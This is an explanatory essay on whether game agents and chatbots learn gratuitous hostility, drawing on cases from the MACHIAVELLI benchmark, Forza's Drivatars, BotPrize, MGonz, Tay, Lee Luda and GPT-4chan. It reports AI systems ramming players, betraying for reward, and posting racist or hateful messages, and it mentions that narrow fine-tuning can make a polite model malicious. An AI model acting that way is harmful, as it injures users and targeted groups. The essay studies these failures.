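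The reward-trained agent behaved less morally than the random one, while the language-model agents earned more points and did less harm than the random agent. This adds only weak evidence against the idea that imitation is the worse source of harm. Language models learn mainly from human writing, but the ones tested included GPT-4, which OpenAI had also tuned to be helpful and avoid harm.

The reward-trained agent's extra harm was probably instrumental. It had the same options as the random agent but learned to prefer those that earned points, so it would betray more often if the stories reward betrayal. The finding may also depend on the choice of stories. *Two flaws in the Machiavelli Benchmark*, a critique by someone who tried to reproduce the results, objects that the developers reported scores for only a subset of the games.

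In a later experiment, a language model behaved more like the reward-trained agent. In *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025), an agent based on Llama 2 7B, a small model from 2023, earned the most points of the language-model agents tested but also committed the most violations. Adding an instruction to behave well lowered its violation score from 103.6 to 97.0 and left its points about the same, so at least some of the violations were unnecessary. If a random agent scores 100, as is usual on this benchmark, the model went from slightly worse than random to slightly better.

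The post *porting machiavelli to inspect* describes a new version of the benchmark and an evaluation of recent Claude models, with scores again scaled so that a random agent gets 100. In a June 2026 run of this version, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 134 for game achievements, only about a third more than the random agent.

A random agent can do serious harm in MACHIAVELLI because human authors wrote all the options and every option moves the story forward. It commits a murder whenever it happens to pick that option, whereas an agent that gave random orders in Diplomacy would hardly ever coordinate an attack. Doing less harm than the random agent in MACHIAVELLI is therefore a low standard. A better baseline would be an agent that always takes the least harmful option available, because any harm it still did would be harm that the story forces on the player.

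## Commercial games whose opponents learned from players

For 18 years, computer-controlled opponents in the Forza racing games learned from players. In 2023 the developers of one branch of the series stopped this, partly because the opponents were picking up players' bad driving. The change provides a rough natural experiment for comparing agents that copy people with agents that don't. The newer opponents still crashed into players' cars. But no collision counts from before and after the change seem to be public, so the evidence consists of interviews, company posts, reviews, complaints and video clips.

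### How a Drivatar learned

Turn 10 Studios introduced Drivatars, the computer opponents in its circuit-racing *Forza Motorsport* games, in 2005, using a method from Microsoft's research laboratory in Cambridge. AI and Games' *How Forza's Drivatar Actually Works* (2021) describes a system with two layers. The lower layer is a controller that works out the speed and steering needed to follow the fastest line around the track. The upper layer, the Drivatar, adjusts the controller so that the car drives more like a particular person.

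For each part of the track, the original Drivatar's network produced several options for steering and throttle. Each had a confidence value that depended on how often the player had driven that way, and the car used the option with the highest value. The car would therefore usually not have reproduced a habit that the player showed on one lap in ten. The network's input was the current part of the racing line, so it could probably learn little about how the player treated other cars. The Drivatar stayed on the player's console unless the player carried it elsewhere on a memory card.

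In 2013, *Forza Motorsport 5* began uploading players' driving to Microsoft's servers, looking for patterns across all of them, and sending AI drivers modelled on them, called Drivatars, to race in other people's games. A year later, Microsoft explained the system in Xbox Wire's guide to *Forza Horizon 2* and said that some opponents might "use your car to bounce off of in tight turns". Leaning on another car to get round a corner faster is instrumental aggression, though the driver of that car may see it as gratuitous. *Forza Horizon* is the open-world branch of the series, made by Playground Games, and its Drivatars reflected a player's aggression and willingness to take shortcuts more than precise braking.

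### Learning to brake-check

Before *Forza Motorsport 5* was released, its director, Dan Greenawalt, explained how such a system could pick up a hostile habit. In an interview that Operation Sports excerpted, he described a driver braking on a straight with another car close behind. Racers call this brake-checking, and people do it to scare the driver behind or cause a crash. Greenawalt said the system "doesn't need to know that". In his example, if 300,000 people out of a million do it, the system learns that people do it, on which tracks, with which cars around them, and whether they do it to friends.

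Leaving circumstances out of the data can change the nature of the copied act. Suppose people mostly brake-check drivers who have just bumped them. If the data include the bump, the copy will also brake-check mostly after being bumped, and will seem to hold a grudge. If the data omit the bump, the copy will brake-check drivers who have done nothing to it, turning the human's retaliation into an unprovoked attack.

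Greenawalt made up the 300,000 figure to illustrate his point, and it doesn't show how often those players brake-checked. If each of them did it on one straight in a thousand, a copy of the average player would do it on about three straights in ten thousand. But Greenawalt added that players had to train their own Drivatars to brake-check, so a habitual brake-checker could produce a Drivatar with the same habit, which would then appear in other people's races.

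He was describing how he thought the system learned while promoting an unreleased game, so his example isn't evidence that any Drivatar brake-checked anyone. Reviewers did notice rough driving, and VideoGamer described opponents in the finished game that "bump you off the road". Some of this came from the developers' settings, since Engadget's *Forza Motorsport 5's 'Drivatar' system fine-tunes the competition* (2013) reports that opponents were more aggressive at higher difficulty settings.

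Players may also have caused some of the ramming. "We didn't train it to run into you," Greenawalt said in ScreenCrush's *Forza Motorsport 5’s Drivatars Will Drive Like Real People, Not Cheap AI*. He had found that many people cut in front of a Drivatar, braked hard and got hit. A player's complaint about being rammed is weak evidence of who caused the collision.

### Filters, switches and rules

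Before the release, the gaming site Siliconera asked whether players would create "Griefatars". Brian Ekberg, the game's community manager, replied that a Drivatar would stop learning while its player drove against the traffic. He also said that an occasional terrible race would not ruin a Drivatar, because it kept learning from later ones. Greenawalt told ScreenCrush that the game did not record people driving backwards or spinning in circles. It did record players cutting corners, and Drivatars learned where to do it.

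Filtering harmful acts out of the data works best when a simple rule can identify them. A program can easily check which way a car is facing, but it would have much more trouble telling a deliberate shove from late braking, since both can end with one car hitting the side of another at a corner. The filter probably removed the most blatant griefing and left much of the ramming.

Turn 10 also reused millions of data points from *Forza Motorsport 5* and *Forza Horizon 2* in *Forza Motorsport 6*, Greenawalt explained in Gamereactor's *Your Forza 5 and Horizon 2 Drivatars are already racing*. Drivatars in this circuit-racing game could therefore start with habits their owners had formed while racing across open fields.

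Other measures limited what a Drivatar did during a race, whatever it had learned. According to GamerMatters' *AI Drivatars In New Forza Motorsport Won’t Learn How To Drive* (2023), some of the older *Forza Motorsport* games had a "Limit Aggression" switch, which was needed because Drivatars had copied bad driving. The switch suggests that aggressive opponents bothered enough customers for Turn 10 to add it. It doesn't show where the aggression came from, because it could work just as well on aggression that the developers had programmed.

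Greenawalt told Ars Technica, in an interview that Dexerto summarised, that players ranged from strict simulation racers to people who "just want to come in and smash everything up". By September 2020, a stricter rule stopped a Drivatar from deliberately hitting your car if its owner was not on your friends list, however that owner drove. Friends' Drivatars apparently still could. Turn 10 enforced limits like this by combining the neural networks with hand-written rules. It also had to sort and refine the data, because the large volume of recordings from the servers had produced "weird inaccuracies" in how the cars drove.

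The developers eventually banned some tactics. According to forum user cormack12's summary of an AI and Games video on the subject, one of the tactics Drivatars were not allowed to use was smashing into players at corners to slow down. Microsoft had advertised very similar behaviour in 2014.

At least one player thought the copies had become too tame. In *Drivatar tech and behavior*, a thread on Forza's own forum, the player wrote that a car with their nephew's name ought to ram them at the first opportunity, but the Drivatar had "all the sharp edges" sanded off. The nephew was presumably on the player's friends list, so the rule about strangers would not explain the lack of ramming. Either another filter had removed it, or the system copied individuals poorly.

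### Turn 10 stops copying players

For the 2023 *Forza Motorsport*, Turn 10 stopped using players' driving. Creative director Chris Esaki said in a livestream that the team had "ripped it all out", according to GamerMatters. "If you're driving like a little hooligan on track," he said, "that'll come through into the game". Esaki also writes in *Forza Motorsport's New AI and Physics Make Every Race Competitive* (2023) that the team needed to reduce aggressive driving. Drivatars would still use the cars and designs of a player's friends, but would no longer drive like them.

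Esaki's account is the best available evidence that Drivatars copied hostile driving in practice, because Turn 10 had the recordings and had spent ten years trying to keep the worst of them out of its races. But he was also promoting the replacement and had other reasons for wanting it. The new AI cars were 13 seconds faster around the Maple Valley track than those in *Forza Motorsport 7*, without cheating. Earlier games had kept races close by secretly changing the AI cars' performance, and Esaki blamed such tricks for many collisions. Turn 10 therefore removed two suspected causes of crashes together, the copied driving and the hidden performance changes.

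It also changed how the cars found their way around the track. Greenawalt told Edge magazine (Readly, 2023) that machine learning now trained the Drivatar to control the car, while a separate program worked out the lines it should follow. The computer drove each track 26,000 times to find the fastest line. Wccftech (2023) reports that the new game had 19 lines for each combination of track, car and weather, whereas *Forza Motorsport 7* had only three, which the developers had added by hand. The older opponents were therefore only partly copies of people.

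Reckless driving continued without the player data, which suggests that copying players was not its only source. Turn 10 Studios' *Changes to Drivatar AI Coming in Forza Motorsport Update 20* (2025) acknowledged that cars in traffic still collided, left the track and merged awkwardly. It also reported that the developers had reduced "unnecessary braking" since the game's release. A driver following a car that brakes for no reason can't easily tell whether it learned brake-checking from people or misjudged the traffic.

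Turn 10 explained that the cars drove well on their ideal line but had to leave it when others were in the way. To fix this, it trained them on several lines of traffic so that they could drive fast side by side. Some of Sony AI's racing agents had also caused collisions when they met cars unlike those they had trained with. In both cases, poor preparation is enough to explain the collisions without assuming hostility. But Turn 10 also wanted "skilled and defensive" opponents, so the developers probably intended some of the hard driving that players dislike.

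A fairer test would keep the human's driving the same. Maple Valley is in both games, so a tester could drive the same steady laps in each, against AI cars set to similar speeds, and count how often one of them ran into the tester's car. The newer game also has different physics and more racing lines, so a lower count would not be entirely due to dropping the player data. Only Turn 10 could isolate the effect of the data, by training the new system with and without recordings of players.

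### Bowie Knife99

Within days of *Forza Horizon 6*'s release in May 2026, players were sharing clips of a Drivatar called Bowie Knife99 that kept ramming them off the road. Windows Central's *WHY IS HE ALWAYS BULLYING ME* took its title from one player's comment about the Drivatar. Xbox's British account wished "everyone except bowie knife99" a happy bank holiday on 25 May.

IGN's *Forza Horizon 6 Has Its Own Boogeyman, and Players are Terrified* (2026) describes the car driving off course to hit its next target. Doing that on purpose would lose the car time and so count as gratuitous, but a clip seldom shows why a car left the course. Cars in the *Horizon* games can drive across country, and Microsoft said in 2014 that Drivatars had begun to find their own shortcuts, so a car that flies over a hill and lands on another may have been taking a shortcut badly. Windows Central and Insider Gaming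 both warn that Bowie Knife99 hits back, but a car that has just been knocked off its line may also hit the attacker while steering back to that line.

The players' own behaviour is easier to classify, because they were giving up their own result to take revenge on a program. Gould's *Forza Horizon 6 players are being terrorised by the plague* describes people ramming Bowie Knife99 into barriers to stop it winning, "even if it costs them the race". If *Forza Horizon 6* still learns from its players, this revenge could become part of the training data.

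Press accounts disagree on whether Bowie Knife99 copies a real player. Smith (2026), in *Forza Horizon 6 Players Are Being Tormented By An Aggressive Driver Online*, cites the gaming site Kotaku for the claim that it does. Smith repeats a popular theory that the player is an influencer who had the game early, but concedes there is no way to be sure. IGN also treats the car as a copy. It found that the Xbox profile with that name was private, and got no reply from the account holder.

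By contrast, Insider Gaming's *Who is BowieKnife99?* says that the driver "seems to be" Playground's own creation, which the game uses to fill empty places when a player has too few friends. A machine-written summary on Game Industry Library claims, without citing a source, that the drivers in *Forza Horizon 6* learn from simulated laps without human data and only borrow players' names. Turn 10 did write in 2025 that its new system prepared the way for better opponents "in our games", but that doesn't establish that Playground used the system.

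A Drivatar can carry a player's name without copying how the player drives, so a real account named Bowie Knife99 would be weak evidence of where its driving came from. MeinMMO's *All players of Forza Horizon 6 have a common arch-nemesis* reports that an editor repeatedly collided with Bowie Knife99 in a test before the game's release. The Drivatar is therefore unlikely to be a copy of someone who tried the game on a whim after launch, which Smith also suggests, unless Playground reused recordings from an older game. The timing is consistent with a tester, a developer, an influencer or an invented driver.

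MeinMMO also reports that Bowie Knife99 drives wildly at low difficulty, ignoring the track and slamming into other drivers, but takes perfect corners at high difficulty. One person's habits are unlikely to change that much, so the difficulty setting probably accounts for much of how the car drives, though a person's recordings may account for the rest.

If Playground kept the 2020 rule, that would also be evidence against the idea that Bowie Knife99 copied its aggression from its owner. Under that rule, a stranger's Drivatar could not ram people on purpose, however violently its owner drove, and Bowie Knife99 is a stranger's Drivatar to nearly everyone who meets it. Its collisions would then have to be accidents or a failure of the rule.

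Bowie Knife99 may also be notorious partly because players meet it so often. According to MeinMMO, it appears in nearly every race. Suppose every AI car has a 2% chance of ramming you in a given race. If Bowie Knife99 is in 90 of your next 100 races and another driver is in one, you should expect 1.8 rammings by Bowie Knife99 and 0.02 by the other, although both drive identically. You are also more likely to remember a name you have seen before, and to post a clip of the ramming once the name is famous.

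Gould points out that other Drivatars were aggressive too, and bestgamerst mentions one called FinalVance with a similar reputation. To find out whether Bowie Knife99 was worse, players would have to record every race, including the uneventful ones, and compare how often each driver rammed others per race, at the same difficulty and in similar cars.

### What the studio said and changed

On 22 May, Playground Games' *Thank You for Playing Forza Horizon 6!* (2026) acknowledged feedback that AI opponents were sometimes "too fast to compete with" and promised to investigate. The post did not mention aggression or Bowie Knife99. However, Pure Xbox's *Four 'Areas Of Improvement' Are Already Being Worked On* (2026) reported the statement alongside fans' complaints that the cars were too aggressive, and Icy Veins wrote that the developers said they were looking into making them less aggressive in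 an update. Readers of either article could easily conclude that the studio had admitted to a problem with aggression.

The first relevant patch came on 15 June. Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Release Notes* (2026) mention better difficulty balancing, and Forza Support's *Forza Horizon 6 Series 2 Update* also lists a fix for how Drivatars behaved at the start of a race. Gould, in *Forza Horizon 6's latest patch may have quelled Bowie Knife99's rage*, hoped this would stop cars driving into players' sides at the start line, but doubted it would change much after the start.

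A patch on 13 July reduced "excessive AI collisions on corner entries", according to Playground Games' *Forza Horizon 6 Italian Exotics Release Notes* (2026). Forza Support lists these collisions as a bug, but developers can also file a habit copied from players as a bug, so the label doesn't identify the cause. The location of the collisions suggests that cars brake too late for the traffic ahead, which they could do whether or not they learned from people.

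These details fit a general fault in the game's drivers somewhat better than a faithful copy of one vicious player, but they don't settle the cause. Playground could narrow it down by stating whether the game's drivers learn from players at all and, if so, whose recordings were used to train this driver.

### A Tekken ghost that learned to teabag

A clip from the fighting game *Tekken 8* is better evidence of copying, because the player who posted it had deliberately taught the computer opponent to taunt. In the *Tekken* games, a "ghost" is an opponent that imitates a player, and Siliconera compared Drivatars to ghosts in 2013. In *Tekken 8*'s Super Ghost Battle mode, people fight a ghost that learns their habits as they play.

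Buzzaria reports that a player called Fergus_TK used a demo released the month before the game to train a ghost to teabag whenever it failed to finish a combo, or chain of hits. In the clip, the ghost's character fails to finish a long combo, crouches a few times as if hesitating, and then crouches again and again.

Copying is by far the most likely explanation, since the ghost crouched repeatedly at the same point where its trainer had been doing it. The crouching has the form of gratuitous aggression, although a taunt aimed at the person who taught it hardly harms anyone. The ghost also taunted after its own mistake, which shows that a copied taunt can mean very little.

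Fergus_TK's clip shows that a ghost can learn a taunt and when to use it. It doesn't show how much training this took, how often the ghost failed to taunt, or how often ghosts taunt when nobody is trying to teach them. Anyone with the game could learn more by training two ghosts of the same character, teabagging after dropped combos while training one but never while training the other, and then counting how often each ghost crouched repeatedly after its next 50 dropped combos.

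The demo evidently had no effective filter on repeated crouching, and a filter would partly defeat the purpose of the mode, because people use ghosts to see their own bad habits. Someone who jumps too often should face a ghost that does the same. A ghost that fights its own trainer also doesn't bother anyone else, whereas a Drivatar raced against strangers who had no say in how its owner drove.

*Mortal Kombat*'s developers tried to deal with teabagging among human players by turning several crouches in a row into a taunt, but players found a way around it. A filter on copied taunts would have similar trouble. If it blocked three crouches within two seconds, a ghost could still learn a slower version from its trainer, and a stricter limit would also block some ordinary ducking.

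## Tests of whether hostility makes a bot seem human

An agent could become hostile without copying griefers. If developers train it to pass for a person, and its judges treat hostility as a sign of a human player, hostile versions will win more votes. BotPrize, a contest for bots that try to pass as human, is a good place to look for this effect. Its judges associated aggression with people, but its results don't show whether any bot gained votes by holding a pointless grudge.

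### How judges could select for taunts

Suppose half the players in a match are bots, and 10% of people but only 1% of bots taunt at least once. A judge should then be 91% sure that a player who taunts is human, but only 48% sure of a player who doesn't. Until judges notice the change, a developer can therefore win the most "human" votes by making the bot taunt in every match, ten times as often as people or an accurate clone would.

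An automatic judge would have a different effect. Świechowski and Ślęzak trained a network to tell people from bots in *Tactical Troops* and suggest that developers could improve their bots until the bots fool such a network. One of its inputs was the damage players did to their own side. A bot that harmed its own soldiers much more or less often than people do would be easier to detect, so training it to fool the network should push it towards the human rate. People rarely shoot through their own soldiers in that game, so the training would probably make the bot less likely to do so.

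A taunt learned from judges' votes helps the agent seem human, even though it is gratuitous if the goal is to win the match. Retraining the agent without the votes should therefore remove the taunt, unless it also helps the agent win.

### What BotPrize judges noticed

In 2008, the computer scientist Philip Hingston started BotPrize, a contest for bots that play the shooting game *Unreal Tournament 2004*. Matches used the game's deathmatch mode, in which players score by killing anyone else. In the first two years, each judge fought one person and one bot for ten minutes, then rated how human each opponent seemed.

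*A New Design for a Turing Test for Bots* (Hingston, 2010) describes a test in which judging was part of the game. Every player, human or bot, carried a special gun with two firing modes, one for opponents the player believed to be human and one for suspected bots. If the guess was correct, the target died and the shooter gained ten points, compared with one for an ordinary kill; if it was wrong, the shooter died and lost ten points. Players could judge each opponent only once, and onlookers could not see which mode they had used. A bot's humanness rating was the percentage of judgements that called it human.

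Hingston also summarised the comments that judges and human players made in 2008 and 2009. They listed aggressiveness as a common feature of people. The features they listed for bots included stubbornness, very accurate shooting, getting stuck and forgetting about opponents.

This is direct evidence that judges link aggression with people, but in a deathmatch such aggression helps a player win. The organisers had also turned off the chat in 2008, so no one could win votes by insulting people. The comments are also ambiguous about grudges, because a bot that hunts one enemy for a whole match might seem human for remembering the enemy or robotic for being stubborn.

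Hingston suggested that bots could learn during play from the judgments made with the gun, and described a simple bot designed to do so. Such training could select for hostility, but the bot best known for its grudges learned to fight in a different way.

### The grudge in UT^2

Two bots reached a humanness rating of 52% in 2012, while the human players averaged 40%, according to UT Austin News' *Artificially Intelligent Game Bots Pass the Turing Test on Turing’s Centenary*. The bots were UT^2, by Jacob Schrum, Igor Karpov and Risto Miikkulainen at the University of Texas at Austin, and MirrorBot, by the Romanian computer scientist Mihai Polceanu. GamesBeat's *How Unreal Tournament bots passed the Turing test* reported that both bots outscored every human, but one of the four human players scored 53.3%.

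These ratings come from few judgements, 27 for UT^2 and 23 for MirrorBot, according to the Texas team's summary, *BotPrize 2012 Champion*. The percentages correspond to 14 and 12 votes for "human", so one fewer would have put either bot below 50%. UT^2's underlying rate could plausibly have been from about 34% to 69%, so the contest doesn't establish that it seemed more human than real people. A perfect imitation of the human players would have scored about 40%, so if UT^2 did seem more human than they did, it must have fitted the judges' idea of a human better than people do.

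Schrum said in the university's announcement that people with a grudge will chase an enemy "even when it's not in their interests", and that the team could mimic this. GamesBeat also mentions vendettas among the human imperfections that the team trained its neural networks to reflect.

The team's own papers suggest that the grudge was programmed. *UT^2*, by Schrum, Karpov and Miikkulainen, describes the 2011 version, which chose between eleven behaviours in a fixed order of priority. Chasing came ninth, and the bot did it when it lost an opponent during a fight. A hand-written routine also chose which opponent to fight. The neural network controlled only movement during combat, such as approaching, retreating or stepping sideways. The researchers evolved it against the game's built-in bots. They kept networks that dealt more damage, took less and bumped into walls less often, and none of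 these criteria rewarded a grudge for its own sake.

UT^2 used recordings of people only to explore the map and to free itself when stuck. For the 2011 version, people made the recordings while running around alone. According to the 2012 summary, the team also collected recordings from ordinary matches but filtered out those made in the presence of opponents. Because the remaining recordings had no enemies in them, the bot is unlikely to have learned to hold a grudge from them.

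Neither paper uses the word "grudge", so Schrum may have meant the chasing rule or something the team added later. If he meant the chasing rule, the grudge was fairly mild. In the 2011 version, the bot gave higher priority to picking up a nearby weapon or a large health bonus, so it would have broken off a chase to do so.

Neither paper reports whether the chasing won the bot votes. The team tested the bot with and without the human recordings, but measured only how long it spent stuck. To measure the effect of the chasing, they would have had to enter two versions of the bot that differed only in the chasing rule. Reliably detecting a rise in "human" votes from 50% to 60% would take nearly 400 judgements of each version, about 14 times as many as UT^2 received in 2012.

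### A winner that copied peaceful opponents

MirrorBot copied its opponent's behaviour. Mora, Gutiérrez-Rodríguez and Fernández-Leiva explain in *Optimising Humanness* that it treated every opponent as unaggressive until that opponent shot at it. An unaggressive opponent was probably a human judge, since judges often stood back to watch. MirrorBot recorded the opponent's aim, movement, jumping, crouching, firing and choice of weapon. It kept its distance, faced the opponent and replayed these actions about a tenth of a second later.

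MirrorBot mostly copied peaceful behaviour, because it normally stopped considering players for copying once they attacked it. Even so, a judge who crouched repeatedly at it would presumably have seen it crouch back, and might have taken this for a taunt. The bot also ruled out very aggressive opponents as unlikely to be human, whereas judges in earlier contests had said the opposite. The difference may come from the judging gun, which gave people a reason to watch instead of fight.

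Polceanu (2013), in *MirrorBot*, argues that the mirroring made the bot seem more human. Another experiment, reported in *Detecting digital chameleons*, supports this. Pairs of people took part in a very simple Turing test with a computer agent, and when the agent mimicked them, they identified the other human less often than by guessing. Mimicry therefore has better experimental support than grudges as a way to pass for human.

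MirrorBot won again in 2014 but scored below 50%. The organisers had changed the test, giving half the weight to online viewers who had not played in the matches.

### Making MirrorBot more aggressive

Mora and colleagues came closer to testing whether aggression itself wins votes. They thought MirrorBot sometimes waited too passively for its opponent to act, so they tried to make it more aggressive. A program varied twelve of the bot's settings and favoured versions that did well in one-minute fights. A kill earned 50 points and a death lost only five, which encouraged reckless attacks.

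The researchers then showed 61 volunteers seven 20-second videos of fights and asked which players were human. Each bot appeared in two videos, so it could receive up to 122 votes. The more aggressive version got 53 and the original got 47, a difference that could easily be chance.

Even a larger difference would have been hard to interpret, because the two versions differed in many ways. The new one pursued a lost target for 5.4 seconds instead of 3.0, spent less time copying opponents and fired more random shots. It was set to treat an enemy as a "nemesis", to be attacked on sight, for 3.2 seconds instead of 8.2, so if anything it singled out enemies for less time. The researchers also chose the final version because it looked the most human to them, rather than for having the highest score. They may therefore have selected for human-likeness as well as aggression.

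All of this aggression was also instrumental. A direct test of gratuitous hostility would use two videos of the same fight, one that ends at the kill and one that continues while the winner crouches over the body. The researchers could add a third in which the winner spends the same few seconds spinning in circles. If judges voted the crouching player human more often than the spinning one, they would be responding to the taunt and not just to any pointless human-looking behaviour.

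### When human-likeness means fewer collisions

Judges can also see gentler behaviour as more human. In *Navigates Like Me* (2023), Milani, Juliani and colleagues asked people to watch pairs of videos of a character running to a target in a combat game. A person controlled the character in one video and an AI agent controlled it in the other. Viewers chose which character moved more like a human would in the real world. With two existing agents, the typical viewer identified the person in five out of six pairs.

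The researchers then built a new agent, trained on reward alone. They added small penalties for swinging the camera suddenly, hitting walls and moving too slowly, and let the agent turn in finer steps. The typical viewer identified the person in half of the pairs, the rate expected from guessing.

Milani and colleagues also classified 395 of the viewers' explanations. People cited smooth movement, apparent purpose, avoiding collisions and responding sensibly to the surroundings. Some could give only a feeling, or said that the character moved as they would. The task had no opponents, so hostility had little chance to come up. But for this kind of movement, training an agent to seem human meant training it to bump into things less.

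Developers who want lifelike opponents may still decide to add hostility. Świechowski and Ślęzak cite research that ranks emotion just behind goals among the most important qualities of a believable bot. They also describe "tilt", a poker term for frustration that makes people play worse and sometimes more aggressively. A bot that imitated tilt after a run of losses might well be more believable, but it would also be more likely to do harm that didn't help it win.

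### The abusive chatbot MGonz

A program has more ways to be hostile in conversation than in a shooting game, and the chatbot MGonz passed as a person partly by being abusive. Mark Humphrys wrote MGonz as a student at University College Dublin and describes it in *How my program passed the Turing Test* (Humphrys, 2008). The program searched each message for certain words and answered with a stock line, often an insult or an intrusive question about sex. It had no memory of earlier messages.

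In 1989 Humphrys set the program to answer messages sent to him over BITNET, a network linking universities, while he was away. That May, a stranger at Drake University in Iowa argued with it for an hour and a half. The stranger noticed that the program repeated itself and complained that it sounded like a robot, but guessed that Humphrys was pressing special keys to send stock phrases.

Humphrys credits surprise and the program's relentless aggression, which he thinks made the stranger too angry and defensive to reason clearly. Rudeness may also have hidden the program's weaknesses, because a rude person who kept ignoring what you said might just be trying to annoy you, while a polite person who did so would seem very odd.

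However, this was only one conversation, and an unusually long one. Several other people who met MGonz without warning backed off almost at once, and Humphrys had no polite version for comparison. Other programmers later put MGonz on the web, where visitors knew it was a program. It still provoked some of them, but none had a long conversation with it like the stranger's. Much of the insults' effect apparently depended on surprise.

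Other chatbots fooled people without abusing them. Humphrys was more impressed by Jenny18, which flirted with strangers. Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled judges through idiosyncrasy, curiosity and occasional grammatical mistakes, according to Coventry University's *Turing test transcripts reveal how chatbot 'Eugene' duped the judges* (2015). Hostility seems to be one of several ways to keep people from noticing that a program doesn't understand them.

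### Seeing malice in a simple program

MGonz also shows how easily people can see personal malice in an accident. When the stranger asked whether two people were using the account, the word "there" in the message matched an entry on the program's list of sexual words, and MGonz replied with a question about the stranger's sex life. The reply looked like a deliberate attempt to humiliate. MGonz did not keep track of the subject after that, but the stranger kept returning to it.

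Players' reports of hostile bots, such as Bowie Knife99 and chess engines that delay an easy win, are poor evidence of motive because players can misjudge their opponents. Świechowski and Ślęzak note that players may accuse a bot of cheating when it has only estimated probabilities well. In the 2012 BotPrize, human players earned points for telling people from bots, yet they called other people bots more often than not.

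Reading a bot's code can settle some of these cases. MGonz had no memory, so it could not hold a grudge. With its original settings, MirrorBot could mark an enemy for attack for only about eight seconds. A player who felt that MirrorBot had hunted them for a whole ten-minute match would have been describing a series of separate encounters, or chance meetings on a small map.

Researchers could measure how often people mistake accidental collisions for deliberate ones by using a bot whose collisions come from a known steering fault. They could show all viewers the same clips, telling half that a person was driving and the other half that a program was. If many viewers in both groups called the collisions deliberate, the clips that players post would be weak evidence of spite, whether a person or a program was driving.

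## Language models trained on human conversation

MGonz insulted people with lines that its programmer had written. A language model can produce insults without a script because it learns from billions of words of human writing, some of it abusive. Chatbots built on human messages have repeated that abuse in public, and models trained only to predict text sometimes turn abusive after a harmless opening. Companies tune their models to be polite, and tuned models seldom show malice in ordinary use. But training on a few thousand examples of bad advice can make a polite model openly malicious, so tuning probably suppresses much of what the model copied without removing it.

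### Why the cloning argument covers insults

A base model is a language model trained only to predict text, before developers tune it to be helpful or polite. It estimates the probability of each possible next word from the text so far, and training raises the probability of the word the writer used. This is behavioural cloning, with the text so far as the situation and the next word as the action, so a perfect base model would insult people as often as human writers did in similar contexts.

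A base model has no match to win, so an insult counts as gratuitous here if it doesn't help with the task or conversation the user started. A villain's threats are useful in a story the user asked for, but gratuitous in reply to a question about car repairs.

The text so far also gives clues about who is writing. Suppose 2% of writers are abusive and insult someone in half of their messages, while everyone else does so in one message out of 200. A message from an unknown writer then has a 1.5% chance of containing an insult. If it does contain one, the chance that the writer is abusive rises to 67%, and the chance of an insult in their next message rises to 34%. An accurate model of these people should therefore turn hostile quickly once a conversation contains hostility, as Cicero's language model did before its messages were filtered.

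### Tay, Lee Luda and GPT-4chan

Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter and two messaging apps on 23 March 2016. Tay imitated the way 18- to 24-year-olds write on social media. Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had built it from public data and from material by its staff, including improvisational comedians. Tay also picked up phrases from the people who wrote to it. It began posting racist and sexist messages, and Microsoft took it offline within 16 hours, after more than 96,000 tweets.

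Users deliberately provoked many of Tay's worst tweets by telling it to repeat after them, and Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack. These tweets resemble the teabagging that a *Tekken 8* player taught to a ghost, because in both cases the person teaching the AI chose the behaviour.

Tay wrote some of its other tweets without being asked to repeat a user's words. For example, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, people tweeted a former name of the transgender athlete Caitlyn Jenner at Tay. It praised her as a hero in one reply and denied that she was a woman in another. Tay also called feminism a "cancer" and later wrote "i love feminism now". A program that copies people who disagree, without tracking whom it is copying, would contradict itself in this way. Microsoft gave few details of how Tay worked, so it is hard to tell whether a given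 insult came from the original data or from that day's users.

More is known about the data behind Lee Luda, a South Korean chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. The company Scatter Lab launched it on Facebook Messenger in December 2020 and took it offline 20 days later. By then it had more than 750,000 users and had made abusive remarks about sexual minorities and disabled people, according to Yonhap's *(News Focus) Chatbot Luda controversy leave questions over AI ethics, data collection* (2021). In one conversation, it said it "really hates" lesbians.

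South Korea's privacy regulator found that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion private messages from 600,000 people, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea*. Luda also chose its replies from a store of 100 million messages by women in their twenties. A real person had therefore presumably typed each hateful sentence Luda sent, but not necessarily about the same subject. For example, someone might have called insects disgusting and creepy, and Luda might have used that message to answer a question about lesbians, turning an ordinary remark into abuse. Scatter Lab could have checked for this by looking up the conversation each reply came from.

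Some users manipulated Luda into sexual conversations and posted screenshots. The hateful replies were easier to get, and asking Luda's opinion of lesbians or pregnant women could be enough. Users probably didn't teach Luda these views, since its developer's chief executive said it did not immediately learn from its chats, according to The Korea Herald's *CEO says controversial AI chatbot ‘Luda’ will socialize in time* (2021). He also conceded that a keyword filter, which Luda had from the start, could not prevent every inappropriate conversation.

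In 2022, the AI researcher and YouTuber Yannic Kilcher deliberately trained a language model to imitate abusive writers. He fine-tuned GPT-J, a freely available base model, on posts from /pol/, a board on the anonymous forum 4chan notorious for racism and other bigotry. The data contained over 134 million posts, according to *Automated Trolling*, a case study of the project. Kilcher called the result GPT-4chan and let it post on the same board. Ten bots wrote 15,000 posts in a day, according to Engadget's *AI trained on 4chan's most hateful board is just as toxic as you'd expect*. They wrote more than 30,000 in all.

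GPT-4chan was abusive without provocation. One person who tried it reported that typing "hi" set off a rant about immigrants. According to The Gradient, an online magazine about AI, Kilcher said in his video that the model captured the board's "mix of offensiveness, nihilism, trolling" and distrust. The board's users identified it as a bot mainly because it posted so often and in so many places. Its abuse apparently didn't give it away, as one would expect if it imitated the board well. Running the same toxicity detector over the bots' posts and ordinary posts would have shown whether both were toxic at the same rate.

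Kilcher repeatedly asked critics for a concrete example of harm, according to Fortune (2022), and he argued elsewhere that people on /pol/ expect both bots and foul language. That may be true of the board's regulars, but he had also released the model, which people downloaded more than 1,400 times before Hugging Face, which hosted it, disabled access. According to The Gradient's article, the release made it easier for others to build abusive bots and aim them at people who didn't expect them.

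### How often models turn abusive

None of these cases shows how often an ordinary base model turns abusive. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) measured this with 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. They cut each sentence in half and had each of five models continue the first half 25 times. They scored the continuations with Perspective API, a commercial program that estimates how likely a comment is to be rude or disrespectful, and counted a continuation as toxic if the estimate was at least 50%.

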